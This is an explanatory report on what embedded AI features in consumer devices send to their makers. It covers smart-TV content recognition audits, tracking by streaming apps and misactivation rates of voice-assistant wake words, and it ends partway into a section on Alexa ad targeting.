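# Embedded AI features in consumer electronics: what they send, whether it harms users, and who can check

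## What the devices do and what the question asks

Embedded AI features are software in consumer devices that recognises speech, images or content, or predicts what the owner wants. Examples include the voice assistant in a smart speaker, the software a television uses to identify the programme on its screen, and the navigation system that lets a robot vacuum cleaner tell a chair leg from a cable. Many of these features rely on an internet connection and use it to send data about the household to the device's maker and sometimes to advertisers. Critics argue that owners do not expect some of this sharing, that some of it harms them, and that neither they nor anyone acting for them can properly check it.

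### Three kinds of device

Televisions and streaming boxes are the most common of these devices. A smart TV has its own operating system and internet connection, and a streaming box or stick gives an older set much the same abilities. Both use recommendation software to pick the programmes shown on the home screen, and they often have voice search. Many televisions also have automatic content recognition (ACR), which samples the picture or sound and matches it against a library to identify what is playing. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Media Nations Scotland 2026* that 72% of UK households had at least one television connected directly to the internet in the first quarter of 2026, not counting sets that go online through a dongle or games console.

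Voice assistants answer spoken requests. The device waits for a wake word, usually the assistant's name, and then records what follows. The best-known devices with an assistant are smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* reports that 35% of US adults had one in February 2026. Some televisions and remote controls also have assistants, so the share of adults with this kind of microphone at home is probably higher.

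The third group, household appliances, is the most varied. A robot vacuum cleaner may map the rooms it cleans, a thermostat may learn when people are at home, and some refrigerators have cameras that recognise food. In the same survey, 13% of adults had a robot vacuum cleaner with AI features, 11% had a thermostat with AI features, and 18% had a doorbell that uses AI. These numbers may be low because Pew first asked people whether they had the device and then whether it had AI features, and an owner who does not know what the software does could easily answer no to the second question.

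### How the data travels

Suppose someone asks a smart speaker for tomorrow's weather. A chip in the speaker compares the sounds in the room with the wake word. When it finds a match, the speaker records the request and usually sends the recording through the home router and internet provider to an endpoint, which is a server address belonging to the maker. Software on the server turns the recording into text, identifies the request, fetches the forecast and sends back a spoken reply. The wake word is detected on the device, but all processing after the recording leaves the house happens on a server.

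Makers use servers because a large speech model or a library of every current television programme does not fit on a cheap chip, and because they can change the software on their own machines at any time without updating millions of devices. The choice matters for privacy because a company can copy, combine and keep whatever reaches its servers, but not data that stays on the device. Even a device that processes data itself may send out the results. A television, for example, can compute a fingerprint of the picture (a short code that stands in for the full image) and send it to a server for matching.

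Devices also send telemetry, which is data about their own operation and use, such as the software version, crashes, Wi-Fi signal strength, and which apps someone opened and for how long. Engineers need much of this data to find faults, but some of it also records what people in the household do. For example, a log entry showing that a streaming app froze at 11.40 on a Tuesday night helps engineers fix the app, but it also shows that someone was up watching.

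Companies use identifiers to connect such records. An advertising identifier is a string of letters and numbers that the operating system assigns to a device so that apps and advertisers can recognise it again. It contains no name, and owners can usually reset it, but it reveals more when combined with other details. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch*, a test of fifteen devices for the product-testing site RTINGS, points out that viewing habits gain commercial value when companies join them to demographic data and IP addresses (the numbers that mark a home's internet connection). A buyer of such data needs to know only which audience group a household belongs to, not who lives there. An account login connects records more reliably than an advertising identifier because it stays the same when the owner resets the identifier or moves to a new television.

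The first party is the maker of the device or service in use, and a third party is any other company that receives the data. On a television, the two can be hard to tell apart. The streaming company Roku licenses its operating system to brands that include Hisense and TCL, so the buyer of one of those sets deals with the brand, Roku, and each streaming service whose app they open. A household can also acquire a new first party without buying anything, when another company buys the maker of its device or software. Walmart bought the television maker Vizio for $2.3 billion, and the Vizio set that O'Keeffe tested required a Vizio/Walmart account before its smart features would work. Fox, a broadcaster, agreed in June 2026 to buy Roku.

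Most of this traffic is encrypted in transit, meaning the device scrambles the data before sending it and only the receiving server has the key to unscramble it. Someone who intercepts the traffic can see where it is going, when it was sent and how much there is, but cannot read the contents. Encryption in transit therefore protects the contents from a neighbour who has broken into the Wi-Fi, from the internet provider and from anyone tapping the line, but not from the company that receives them. The owner of the device normally has no key either, so they cannot read what their own television sends. When O'Keeffe recorded the traffic of ten televisions, a monitor and four streaming devices, he could usually identify the destination servers, the timing and the volume, but could not read the full contents of every transmission.

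### Why makers collect it

Some data collection is necessary for the features to work. A server must receive a question before it can answer it, and a television can identify an unfamiliar film only by comparing it with a reference. Two of the sets that O'Keeffe examined, a Hisense and a TCL, offered content recognition as a way to adjust picture and sound automatically to whatever was playing, which some owners will want.

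Makers also use the data to improve their products. Recordings of misheard requests help engineers train better speech recognition, and records of which buttons people press help them rearrange menus. In its second-quarter letter to shareholders, Roku (2026) attributed the design of its new home screen partly to "deep behavioral insights" and direct customer feedback.

Recommendation is another reason, and it serves the company as well as the owner. Good suggestions spare viewers a search, and they also sell subscriptions. In its letter for the last quarter of 2025, Roku (2026) credited its home screen and the discovery features around it with more than half of the subscription sign-ups on its platform. Roku is also adding AI to its search function, meant to interpret vague requests based on a mood. In its second-quarter letter, it told investors that better search could bring in more subscribers,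 increase the hours of viewing it can earn money from, and make advertising perform better.

Advertising is the reason that matters most to the dispute, and Roku's accounts give an idea of how much money is involved. In 2025, Roku took in $4.145 billion from what it calls its platform, mainly advertising and the distribution of streaming services, and $592 million from device sales. It made a gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of supplying what it sold) of $2.156 billion on the platform and a gross loss of $82 million on devices. Roku therefore spent about $1.14 to supply each dollar's worth of hardware it sold, and made up the loss through its platform after the sale.

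The pattern has continued in 2026. Roku attributed its gross profit on devices in the second quarter to a refund of import tariffs, without which the margin would have been minus 7.6%. Advertising alone brought in $727.4 million in the third quarter, 23% more than a year earlier, according to the company filing cited in *Roku ad revenue gains 23% to $727m* (Rijo, 2026). Before its sale, Vizio also lost money on devices and made a profit on advertising and services, according to O'Keeffe.

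The platform figure includes revenue that does not come from viewers' data. Subscriptions made up $548 million of the $1.22 billion that the platform earned in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the advertising revenue does not depend on knowing the viewer either, since advertisers would pay something for a home-screen banner even if every household saw the same one. The accounts do not separate this revenue from advertising that does depend on viewers' data. The device figure covers only the players and televisions that Roku sells itself, and leaves out the sets that partner brands make and sell with its software, which account for most of the units. Roku also does not represent all of consumer electronics. A company that sells refrigerators presumably still earns most of its money from them, so it has a weaker incentive to collect data for advertisers. The accounts do show that, for at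 least one large television platform, the business after the sale pays for the hardware, and that the company presents its "first-party data" to investors as one of its advantages in that business.

Advertising also involves the third parties. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly three quarters of the spending on video advertisements within programmes on Roku's platform came through demand-side platforms run by other companies. These systems bid automatically for advertising slots on behalf of advertisers. In automated bidding, bidders generally receive some description of the device or household that would be shown the advertisement, often with an advertising identifier, so that they can decide what the slot is worth.

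None of this is improper in itself. O'Keeffe, who is critical of the industry, accepts that advertising and data can pay for cheaper televisions and that some shoppers would make that trade. He objects that most shoppers never learn the terms before they buy.

### The claim in four premises

The criticism of these devices becomes easier to test once it is broken into separate statements:

1. The features send data that owners do not expect.
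2. Some of these data flows do harm.
3. Owners cannot check them.
4. Outside testers, privacy notices, off switches and regulators do not close the gap.

The first premise is about owners as well as devices. A recording of network traffic can show that a television contacts a certain server every minute, but not that its owner would be surprised. That requires evidence from owners, and general unease about AI is a poor substitute. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that roughly seven in ten expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone can expect this and still not know that a television may analyse the picture from a laptop plugged into it. O'Keeffe's statement that far fewer buyers know about the data collection than about the advertising is plausible, but he tested televisions and their set-up screens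 and did not ask buyers what they believed.

A data flow can be unexpected but harmless. Few owners think about the crash reports their vacuum cleaner sends, and few would have reason to mind. The premise requires only that some flows do harm, so one well-documented kind of harmful flow would make it true, though that would be little evidence about the other kinds.

In the third premise, to check means to find out without relying on the company's word. Reading a privacy policy doesn't count, because an owner learns only what the company says it does. Turning off a setting doesn't count either, because seeing the switch move to "off" doesn't show whether the device's behavior has changed.

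The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. People cannot check an aeroplane's brakes or a medicine's contents themselves either, but they manage well enough because someone competent checks for them. If testers and regulators could do the same for televisions and speakers, the situation would be tolerable even if the first three premises were all true. The answer may also differ between devices or between kinds of data.

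The evidence on all four varies in strength. O'Keeffe observed regular bursts of traffic from a Samsung television to a server with "samsungacr" in its name. He could not decrypt them, so the claim that they carried information about viewing is an inference from the server's name, the timing and the effect of the privacy setting. The inference is good, but it is weaker evidence than reading the contents would be. An accusation in a lawsuit against a television maker is weaker still until a court has tested it or the company has admitted it.

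### What an audit has to establish

In this report, an audit is an examination that establishes five things about a device: what data it collects, when it collects the data, who receives the data, how long the recipients keep it, and whether the device and the companies obey the owner's settings. An examination that establishes only some of these may still be useful, but the owner must trust the company about the rest.

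Collection happens in the home, where the device's microphone, camera and screen are, along with the software that decides when to take a sample. In principle, an investigator with full access to the device could determine what it collects and when. In practice, the software is closed and the traffic is encrypted, so collection can be hard to observe even inside the owner's house. A device can also store data and send them hours later, so the time of sending can be a poor guide to the time of collection. After the transmission, companies can create new data. For example, a server might infer from a month of programmes that a household probably has small children. Examining the television would not reveal this inference because no sensor collected it.

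Data retention happens almost entirely on the servers, so a recording looks the same when it leaves the house whether the company deletes it after a minute or keeps it for ten years.

Testing at home can only partly answer the remaining two questions, which are who receives the data and whether the settings work. An investigator can see the first recipient, or at least the address of its server, but if that company passes the data on to an advertiser, the copy travels between data centres and never touches the home network. If an opt-out is supposed to stop a television from sending something, a tester can check whether the traffic stops. But some opt-outs are only supposed to stop the company from using the data for advertising, while the television continues to send it for other purposes. The traffic may then look the same as before, and only someone with access to the company's systems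 can tell whether anything has changed.

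## How televisions identify what is on the screen

A television's software can easily record which channel the tuner is on and which apps someone opens. Content from games consoles, laptops and cable boxes is harder to identify, because their HDMI cables deliver pictures and sound without the title of the programme. Automatic content recognition (ACR) identifies content from the picture or sound itself. A course page from Coastal Carolina University gives these external devices as the reason televisions use ACR.

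The technology grew out of song recognition, and makers first promoted it as a way to add interactive features. *ACR* (Rijo, 2026) dates LG's first version, LivePlus, to August 2013. Advertising soon became the main use. Vizio began collecting second-by-second viewing data from its sets in February 2014.

### Sampling, fingerprinting and sending

ACR identifies what is on the screen by comparing it with a library of known material. Rijo explains that the company running the service collects broadcast feeds, streamed programmes and advertisements, and computes reference fingerprints from short stretches of their video or sound. Software on the television samples whatever is playing, computes fingerprints from the samples and sends them to a server, which searches the library for a match and returns the identification with a timestamp.

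Televisions sample what is on the screen far more often than they send data. In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) recorded the traffic of Samsung and LG sets and compared it with the makers' documents. According to Samsung's guide for advertisers, its televisions sample every 500 milliseconds. The Samsung set sent data about once a minute, so each upload would cover about 120 samples. LG's documentation gives an interval of 10 milliseconds, and the LG set sent data every 15 seconds, so each upload would cover 1,500 samples.

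The researchers observed how often the sets send data, but the sampling intervals are the makers' own figures. Because the sets sample more often than they send, the researchers inferred that they send samples in batches. LG's figure, which amounts to a hundred samples a second, is hard to take literally because most video has between 24 and 60 frames a second, so the set would capture many frames more than once.

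### How a fingerprint survives changes of size and volume

Anselmi and colleagues describe a fingerprint as essentially a hash, a short code that a program computes from a larger piece of data. For ACR, the code must stay nearly the same despite small changes in the picture, because the same film looks slightly different each time a broadcaster compresses it or a set stretches it to fit the screen. The hashes that protect passwords would not work for this, because they change completely if a single character of the input changes.

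The companies that run ACR generally do not publish their methods, but a simple textbook method shows how such a code can work. A program shrinks a frame to a grid of nine columns and eight rows and converts it to shades of grey. It then compares each cell with the one to its right, writing 1 if the left cell is brighter and 0 otherwise. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the eight rows produce a 64-bit code for the frame.

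The size of the original frame hardly affects the code, because every version is resized to the same small grid. Brightness also has little effect, because the code records only which of two neighbouring cells is brighter. For example, if three neighbouring cells have brightness values of 40, 90 and 70, the two comparisons give 0 and 1. Raising the brightness by a fifth changes the values to 48, 108 and 84, but the results of the comparisons stay the same.

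Compression, subtitles or a channel logo may change a few bits of a frame's code, so the server has to accept near matches. The codes of two unrelated frames would typically differ in about half of their 64 bits, so a difference of only three or four is good evidence that the picture is the same. One matching frame may not identify the programme, since thousands of films contain a black screen. Matching a series of samples in order is much more reliable, and it also shows how far into the programme the viewer is.

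A program can fingerprint sound in a similar way. It splits a recording into its frequencies and notes the frequency and time of the strongest peaks, for example a peak at 440 hertz followed a fifth of a second later by one at 660 hertz. Turning up the volume makes both peaks stronger but does not change their frequencies or the time between them. A fingerprint made of many such pairs can still be matched despite some background noise, which is why a phone can recognise a song in a busy café.

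### What someone could reconstruct from a fingerprint

Nobody could turn the 64-bit code in this example back into the picture it came from, because an enormous number of different pictures share each code and 64 bits are too few to record the words of an email or the details of a face. However, anyone with the reference library can look up the code and identify the programme, which is the purpose of the system.

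A family photograph or a spreadsheet should not match anything in a library of programmes, but the server would still receive its fingerprint. The company could keep the fingerprint and compare it with a larger library later. Someone who had a copy of an image could also compute its fingerprint and check whether a household had displayed it.

How much a real fingerprint reveals depends on its detail. A finer grid with a colour for each cell would amount to a small version of the picture. Published descriptions differ on what televisions send. UC Davis' article *Your Smart TV is Watching What You Watch* says that they send "snapshots" to the manufacturer, but the paper it describes, by Anselmi and colleagues, says that they send fingerprints.

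The amount of traffic supports the paper. In an hour of broadcast television, the Samsung set in the UK exchanged 441 kilobytes with the server that Anselmi and colleagues believe receives its fingerprints. That is about 61 bytes for each of the 7,200 samples, including the server's replies. Even a heavily compressed screenshot with legible text normally takes tens of thousands of bytes, so the set cannot have sent one to that server for every sample. The traffic is encrypted, so nobody can rule out that it included one very small picture a minute. A Texas lawsuit against Hisense, which Rijo cites, alleges that ACR can capture 7,200 images an hour, but software can capture images inside the set without sending them anywhere.

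### Linking a match to a household

A match identifies only a programme, but it becomes part of a viewing record when the company stores it with something that identifies the device. According to Rijo, this log contains a device identifier, an IP address, a code for the programme and the times it was on the screen. Using fingerprints does not limit this log, because the company has the title once the server finds a match. Anselmi and colleagues point out that viewing habits can be distinctive enough to identify someone.

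In the researchers' tests, the television contacted the same servers in much the same pattern whether or not the owner had logged in to an account on it. They therefore assume that the companies link viewing records by advertising identifier or IP address. The researchers could not read the data to confirm this, but if they are right, logging out gives an owner little protection.

The IP address also connects the television to other devices. Phones and laptops on the home Wi-Fi usually share one public address with the television, so an advertiser can advertise to the phones in a household that has just seen its commercial and check whether someone there later visited its website. Companies may also add information from other sources. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said in 2017 that Vizio had attached details such as age, income, marital status and home value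 to viewing data before selling it.

Advertisers often buy ACR data in the form of audience groups, such as households that watched a certain sports league or a competitor's commercial. In October 2025, the advertising company Nexxen licensed ACR-based audience groups to Yahoo's ad-buying system in the US, the UK and Germany. Other customers use the logs to measure audiences. For example, the ratings company Nielsen gained access to LG's data in 2023.

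The company that runs ACR may not be the one whose name is on the television. Samsung has its own system, but LG's belongs to Alphonso, a data company now trading as LG Ad Solutions, in which LG bought a controlling stake in 2021. Samba TV, an independent supplier, says that 24 television brands include its technology. LG Ad Solutions said in October 2025 that its data came from more than 33 million US sets whose owners had opted in. Anselmi and colleagues describe opting in as the default choice during setup, so that figure does not show how many people wanted the feature.

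### The 2024 audit of Samsung and LG sets

Anselmi and colleagues conducted what they call a black-box audit, which infers what a device does from its inputs and network traffic, without access to its code or the maker's servers. They chose Samsung and LG because the two brands had about 23% and 18% of the market, and they ran the same experiments in the UK and California. Each television connected to the internet through a computer that recorded all its traffic. The researchers used smart plugs to switch the sets on and off, and phones running a remote control app to select what was on screen.

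Each experiment lasted an hour and tested one of six uses:

- leaving the set on its home screen
- watching a broadcast channel through an aerial
- watching a channel on the maker's own free streaming service (Samsung TV Plus or LG Channels)
- watching Netflix or YouTube in an app
- using the set as a screen for a laptop or games console connected by HDMI
- casting YouTube videos from a phone or laptop over Wi-Fi

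The researchers repeated these experiments with the owner's account logged in and logged out, and with the advertising and tracking settings accepted and refused. They always accepted the terms of service and privacy policy, because most of the smart features do not work otherwise.

The researchers identified ACR traffic by looking for servers with "acr" in their names. The makers have not documented which servers they use, but privacy tools already listed these addresses as trackers, and the sets contacted them at regular intervals. This method would miss ACR data sent to a server with an ordinary name, and the researchers warn that it may not work for other brands. In their forthcoming *Watching the Watchers*, Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues (2027) play known content and look for servers whose traffic responds to it, instead of relying on names.

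The table below gives the traffic in kilobytes when the owner is logged in and has accepted tracking. The LG columns cover its only ACR address. The Samsung columns cover the address that probably receives fingerprints, but not others that seem to handle logs and settings.

| Use of the television | LG, UK | LG, US | Samsung, UK | Samsung, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | 265 | 215 | none recorded | none recorded |
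| Broadcast channel | 4,760 | 4,583 | 441 | 184 |
| Maker's free streaming service | 263 | 4,948 | 9 | 177 |
| Netflix or YouTube app | 264 | 215 | 9 | none recorded |
| HDMI device | 4,297 | 4,125 | 205 | 149 |
| Casting from a phone or laptop | 266 | 240 | 30 | none recorded |

When connected by HDMI to a laptop browsing the web and playing YouTube videos, or to a console running popular games, the LG set sent and received almost as much ACR data as it did during broadcast television. Someone who uses a television as a computer monitor could reasonably expect it only to display the picture. The traffic suggests that the set kept sampling the screen and sending fingerprints, although it does not show how much the server identified.

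The paper reports no ACR traffic during Netflix or YouTube, but its tables show a low level. On the British LG set, the amount was almost the same with an app open as on the home screen, where there is no programme to recognise. The set was most likely only keeping its connection to the server open, and the researchers also think it may not have been sending fingerprints. They suggest copyright or agreements with the streaming services may be the reason, and cite a technology supplier's statement that Netflix prefers ACR to be off during its programmes.

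The US and the UK differed most clearly in ACR traffic from the makers' free streaming services. In the US, LG Channels produced more ACR traffic than a broadcast channel, but in the UK it produced no more than the home screen. Samsung TV Plus showed the same pattern. The researchers think the services may have different agreements with programme suppliers in the two countries, and mention data protection law as another possible influence. Traffic recordings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

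The US sets contacted only servers in the US. In the UK, the LG set contacted a server in Amsterdam, while the Samsung set contacted servers in London, Amsterdam and New York. Anselmi and colleagues raise the concern that Samsung might store British viewing data in the US, where different privacy rules apply. However, the New York server probably supplied settings, since it had "log-config" in its name and exchanged only about 10 kilobytes in each experiment.

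The researchers then turned off tracking by changing eleven settings on the LG set and six on the Samsung. In both countries, the televisions stopped contacting the ACR servers and did not contact any new servers with "acr" in their names. Because the researchers changed the settings together, the experiment does not show what each one does. The finding dates from 2024 and covers only two brands. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Smart TV Privacy Settings May Not Stop Tracking Traffic, Researchers Find* that some televisions have since continued to send ACR-related traffic after an opt-out.

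Newer tests do not necessarily contradict the earlier findings about apps. *Testing Smart TV Tracking* (Côté, 2026), an earlier report on the RTINGS tests that O'Keeffe describes, found regular bursts of ACR-related traffic from an LG G5 during Netflix, YouTube and Plex, during a video from a USB drive, and on the home screen. Côté concludes that ACR was not limited to certain apps or inputs. However, the LG set in the 2024 audit also sent small bursts every 15 seconds when it was probably not sending fingerprints, so the G5's bursts may not have contained fingerprints either. Côté also plots a Samsung server's traffic during Netflix, but the earlier researchers thought that server handled logs.

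The two sets of tests gave consistent results for HDMI. Côté recorded much larger and more frequent bursts from the LG set when it was showing a PlayStation game or a laptop's web browser. The evidence that ACR covers external devices is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it covers streaming apps.

### How recommendations use viewing data

A television's home screen can base its suggestions on the apps and programmes someone has opened, their searches, and what ACR has identified. How much each of these counts is usually unclear. Samba TV used ACR to suggest programmes, according to *The TV is Smart and Full of Trackers* (Varmarken, Le and colleagues, 2020). The LG set in the 2024 audit had separate settings for content recommendations and viewing information, so an owner could refuse one and keep the other. Nobody tested whether the suggestions then became worse. Techlicious,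 a consumer technology site, says that turning off ACR usually makes recommendations less personal and removes some "continue watching" features.

Many of these features could work with less data. A list of the most popular programmes needs no data from the household that sees it. A "continue watching" row needs only the title and the point where the viewer stopped, which the set could store itself. The set could also handle some searches itself. A list of 100,000 titles at 100 bytes each would take up only 10 megabytes, although the set would have to update it regularly. A request for "something cheerful" is harder to handle on the set, because the software that interprets it may be too large for a cheap television.

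Suggestions based on what similar viewers liked need data from many households, because a company has to learn which programmes the same people tend to watch. It could then send each television a table of related titles. The television could combine the table with its own viewing history to choose suggestions, without sending that history anywhere. The company would still need some households to share their data to keep the table up to date.

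ACR is useful for recommendations mainly when people watch through a cable box or another external device. For broadcast channels, the set already records which channel it is tuned to and can look up the programme in a guide. For streaming apps, the television's software may record that Netflix is open but not which film is playing, though the app could supply the title. O'Keeffe reports that Apple's TV app can use viewing information from other streaming services with the user's permission, so it doesn't need to sample the screen.

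For some programmes, even the matching could happen on the television. With the simple 64-bit code, two samples a second take up 57,600 bytes for each hour of video, so fingerprints for 10,000 hours would fill about 576 megabytes, which is a lot for a cheap set but not impossible. Live broadcasts would be the main problem, since nobody can compute their fingerprints in advance. The picture modes on some Hisense and TCL sets may not need a library of fingerprints at all. If a set only has to tell sport from film to adjust its colours, software on the device could probably distinguish them without identifying the programme.

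### Tracking by apps

Streaming apps do not need ACR, because the service has to know which programme to send. When someone watches Netflix on an LG set, LG may receive no fingerprints, but Netflix still has a complete record of what they watched. Many apps also contain code from advertising and measurement companies, which can send information directly from the television to those companies.

In the largest of the older studies, Varmarken and colleagues first recorded the traffic of 57 televisions and streaming devices in 41 US homes for about three weeks in 2018. Video services accounted for much of the traffic, but the devices also contacted advertising and tracking companies, and the Samsung televisions often contacted Samsung's ACR servers. The researchers could not tell from these recordings which app produced which traffic, so they wrote software to open apps in the laboratory and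 try to play videos. They tested 1,044 apps on Roku and 1,010 on Amazon's Fire TV, each for about 15 minutes.

Around 60% of the apps contacted only a handful of advertising and tracking servers. About a tenth contacted many more, at least 20 per app on Roku and at least 10 on Fire TV. A few developers made most of the Roku apps that contacted the most servers, and one company, Future Today, made about half of them. Google's advertising service DoubleClick received traffic from 58% of the Roku apps and 35% of the Fire TV apps.

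The researchers also looked for identifiers in the traffic. They could decrypt most of it on Fire TV, but on Roku they could read only what the apps had sent without encryption, so the Roku figures are minimums. On Roku, 263 apps sent the advertising identifier to third parties and 128 sent the device's serial number. On Fire TV, most of this data went to Amazon, and 697 apps sent the advertising identifier together with the serial number and another permanent identifier to an Amazon address that appeared to be used for requesting advertisements.

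A company that receives a device's advertising identifier along with its serial number or an account login can link the old advertising identifier to the new one after a reset. Varmarken and colleagues found ten Roku apps, including Pluto TV and PBS, that sent both the serial number and the advertising identifier to third parties. Those companies could have linked the records, but the traffic doesn't show whether they did.

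Varmarken and colleagues cite a study by Jingjing Ren and others of many kinds of connected device, in which televisions contacted more third parties than any other category. Anselmi and colleagues cite work from 2022 by Marcos Tileria and Jorge Blasco that found similar tracking on Android televisions. All of this research is several years old, and the apps and app store rules may have changed since.

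There is much less recent evidence about apps. On a Samsung S95F running Netflix in 2026, Côté recorded regular traffic to a Netflix logging server whether ACR was on or off. He did not consider this unusual because streaming apps commonly send logs and performance data to their own servers. The test covered one service on one set and did not look for serial numbers or advertising identifiers, so it does not show whether the practices researchers found in 2020 have become rarer or more common.

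## When voice assistants record and what they send

A smart speaker's microphone stays on while the device waits for its wake word, so a voice assistant may record things that nobody meant to record. Makers say the speaker discards this sound unless it detects the word. But detection is imperfect, and when the speaker mistakes another sound for the wake word, it can send part of a private conversation to a server.

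### From the microphone to the server

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes how Echo speakers detect the wake word, and the company's current help pages describe nearly the same process. The microphones feed sound into a buffer, a small temporary memory that the device continuously overwrites. A detector checks the buffer for the acoustic pattern of the wake word, and the speaker sends no audio until the detector finds a match.

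When the detector finds a match, the speaker turns on a light and starts streaming sound to Amazon. The stream includes a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word, which the buffer still holds. A more powerful detector on the server then checks the recording for the wake word. If that detector does not find it, the server ends the stream.

If the server confirms the wake word, speech recognition software produces several possible transcripts and a confidence score for each. For a question about the weather, one transcript might contain "weather" and another "whether". Another program extracts the type of request (a forecast) and the details (the place and the day) from the best transcript. It passes these to a skill, Amazon's name for an app on Alexa, which may belong to another company. The skill returns the answer as text, and the server converts it to speech.

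A single question produces a recording, a transcript, a record of the request's type and details, and the text of the answer. In 2018, Amazon said that it stored all of these and used some of them to train its software. Skill developers received the content of a request but not the recording.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, independently checked part of this account. They gained full control of a first-generation Echo and extracted its encryption keys to read its traffic. The Echo sent sound from the microphone only while its light was on. For other makers' speakers, the researchers had to rely on patterns in the encrypted traffic. These suggested the same behaviour in all but a Xiaomi speaker, which seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word without turning on its light.

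The researchers also found that the Echo used fingerprints, much as a television with ACR does. It stored 50 of them, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, so that a commercial containing the word "Alexa" would not wake it. Amazon's servers held a larger set. The speaker regularly reported matches to Amazon, and the researchers warned that the company could use these reports to build viewing profiles, though they did not find that it had. The Echo checked for matches when it was about to stream a recording, so the reports would give a much patchier record of viewing than ACR does.

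### Missed requests and misactivations

The detector has to be small enough to run all the time on cheap hardware. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, the model for one wake word took up less than 2 megabytes, and detection used about half of the processor's time. The detector scored sounds from 0 to 1, and the speaker started recording when the score was above 0.57. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the speaker sent no audio.

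Any such threshold involves a trade-off between missed requests and unwanted recordings. Suppose someone says "Alexa" from the next room while a kettle is boiling, and the detector scores this 0.50. Later, an actor on television says "a lesson", which sounds similar and scores 0.60. With a threshold of 0.57, the device misses the request and records the television. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would prevent the recording, but the device would still miss the request and would probably miss others too. Lowering it to 0.45 would catch the request, but the device would also record the television and more sounds like it. Only a detector that scored the real wake word higher than the similar phrase could avoid both errors.

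Amazon's Echo lowered its threshold to 0.43 while playing music or making a call, presumably because the speaker's own sound makes the wake word harder to recognise. Since April 2020, Google has let owners adjust how readily its speakers respond.

Even a very accurate detector makes mistakes because it runs for so long. A detector that produced ten scores a second would produce 360,000 in ten hours. One mistake in that time would be an error rate of less than three in a million, or 0.1 misactivations an hour. At that rate, a household with ten hours of conversation and television a day would have one misactivation a day, or 365 a year. If the household also made ten real requests a day, one in eleven of its recordings would be unintended.

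The second check on the server shortens many of these recordings but cannot prevent them, because the speaker has to send the sound for the server to check it. When the server rejected a recording, the Echo had already sent at least one or two seconds, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. When the server wrongly accepted the sound too, the speaker could easily send ten seconds or more. Schönherr and colleagues found that, for many wake words, the server wrongly accepted about half of the sounds that had falsely triggered the speaker. At that rate, the household in the example would send about 180 very short clips a year and about 180 longer recordings that the server treated as requests.

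### How often speakers misactivate

Two experiments from 2020 give an idea of the real rates. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of programmes from twelve Netflix series, containing more than a million words, to seven speakers: four Amazon Echo Dots, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which used Microsoft's assistant, Cortana. They chose television because it offers hundreds of voices and its subtitles provide a transcript.

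The speakers stood in an insulated cabinet, where a camera filmed their lights. The researchers also recorded the network traffic and checked the activity logs that Amazon and Google give owners. They played all the programmes twice in the US and twice in the UK, where the Invoke was not on sale. They did not count an activation as a misactivation if the subtitles contained the wake word within 20 seconds of it.

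In the US, the Invoke had 54 distinct misactivations, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had 53, and the HomePod had 51. Dubois and colleagues give the highest of these rates as 0.40 misactivations an hour. They divided the distinct misactivations from two playings by the length of one playing, so the average during a single playing was between 0.2 and 0.4 an hour. At that rate, a household with ten hours of similar dialogue a day would have two to four misactivations daily. The highest rate for any one series was 0.95 an hour, for the same Echo Dot during *Riverdale*.

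Half of the HomePod's misactivations lasted at least four seconds, and a tenth lasted at least ten. Ten seconds of the dialogue averaged about 22 words, enough to include a name and a diagnosis. The researchers found no evidence that any speaker recorded constantly.

Some triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "I'm sorry" for "Hey Siri" and "pickle" for "Echo". Others had no obvious resemblance, and the researchers often could not reproduce a misactivation by reading the words aloud. Most misactivations occurred in fewer than a quarter of repeated playings, so an owner could not easily learn which phrases to avoid. Spanish dialogue and indistinct English seemed to cause more misactivations. If the same is true in homes, people who speak another language or have a strong accent may be recorded by accident more often.

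The activity logs for the Amazon and Google speakers matched what the camera detected in more than 96% of cases, so they were a fairly reliable way for owners to find misactivations. The logs missed four misactivations that the camera detected, and the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio in three of them. Four cases are too few to suggest secret recording. Apple and Microsoft did not let owners see their recordings, so people with a HomePod or an Invoke had to notice the light.

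Schönherr and colleagues attached a light sensor to each of eleven speakers in a soundproof chamber and played 24-hour samples of television series, news and speech recordings. They replayed each suspected misactivation ten times to confirm it, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander". The table shows the results for the English wake words over 13 samples, or about 312 hours.

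| Wake word | Misactivations | Per hour of material |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 0.63 |
| Alexa | 100 | 0.32 |
| Computer | 80 | 0.26 |
| Amazon | 67 | 0.21 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.14 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 0.07 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.03 |

Cortana did much better once the second check is included, since only eight of its misactivations got past Microsoft's server.

The HomePod was among the worst speakers in one experiment and the best in the other, and its hourly misactivation rates differ by a factor of more than ten. Schönherr and colleagues counted only misactivations that they could reproduce. This would lower their figure, but not by enough to explain the difference, because even a sound that sets off a speaker one time in ten has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten replays. Apple may have improved the software between the two experiments, and the programmes,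 volume and rooms also differed. The rate for any one speaker is uncertain, but both experiments show that misactivations were a normal part of using these devices.

These numbers may also not apply to current speakers, because makers update their detectors over the internet. The Echo Dots reacted less often to the same audio in February 2020 than in November 2019. Misactivations still happen, though. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* acknowledge that a device may respond to the name "Alex" or to someone saying "Alexa" on television. According to the FAQs, owners can play and delete the recordings in the activity log.

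### Do requests feed advertising profiles?

Recordings people make intentionally can also have unexpected uses. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) tested whether requests to an Echo affect the ads someone sees on the web. The researchers could not observe Amazon's servers, so they looked for effects of the data elsewhere.

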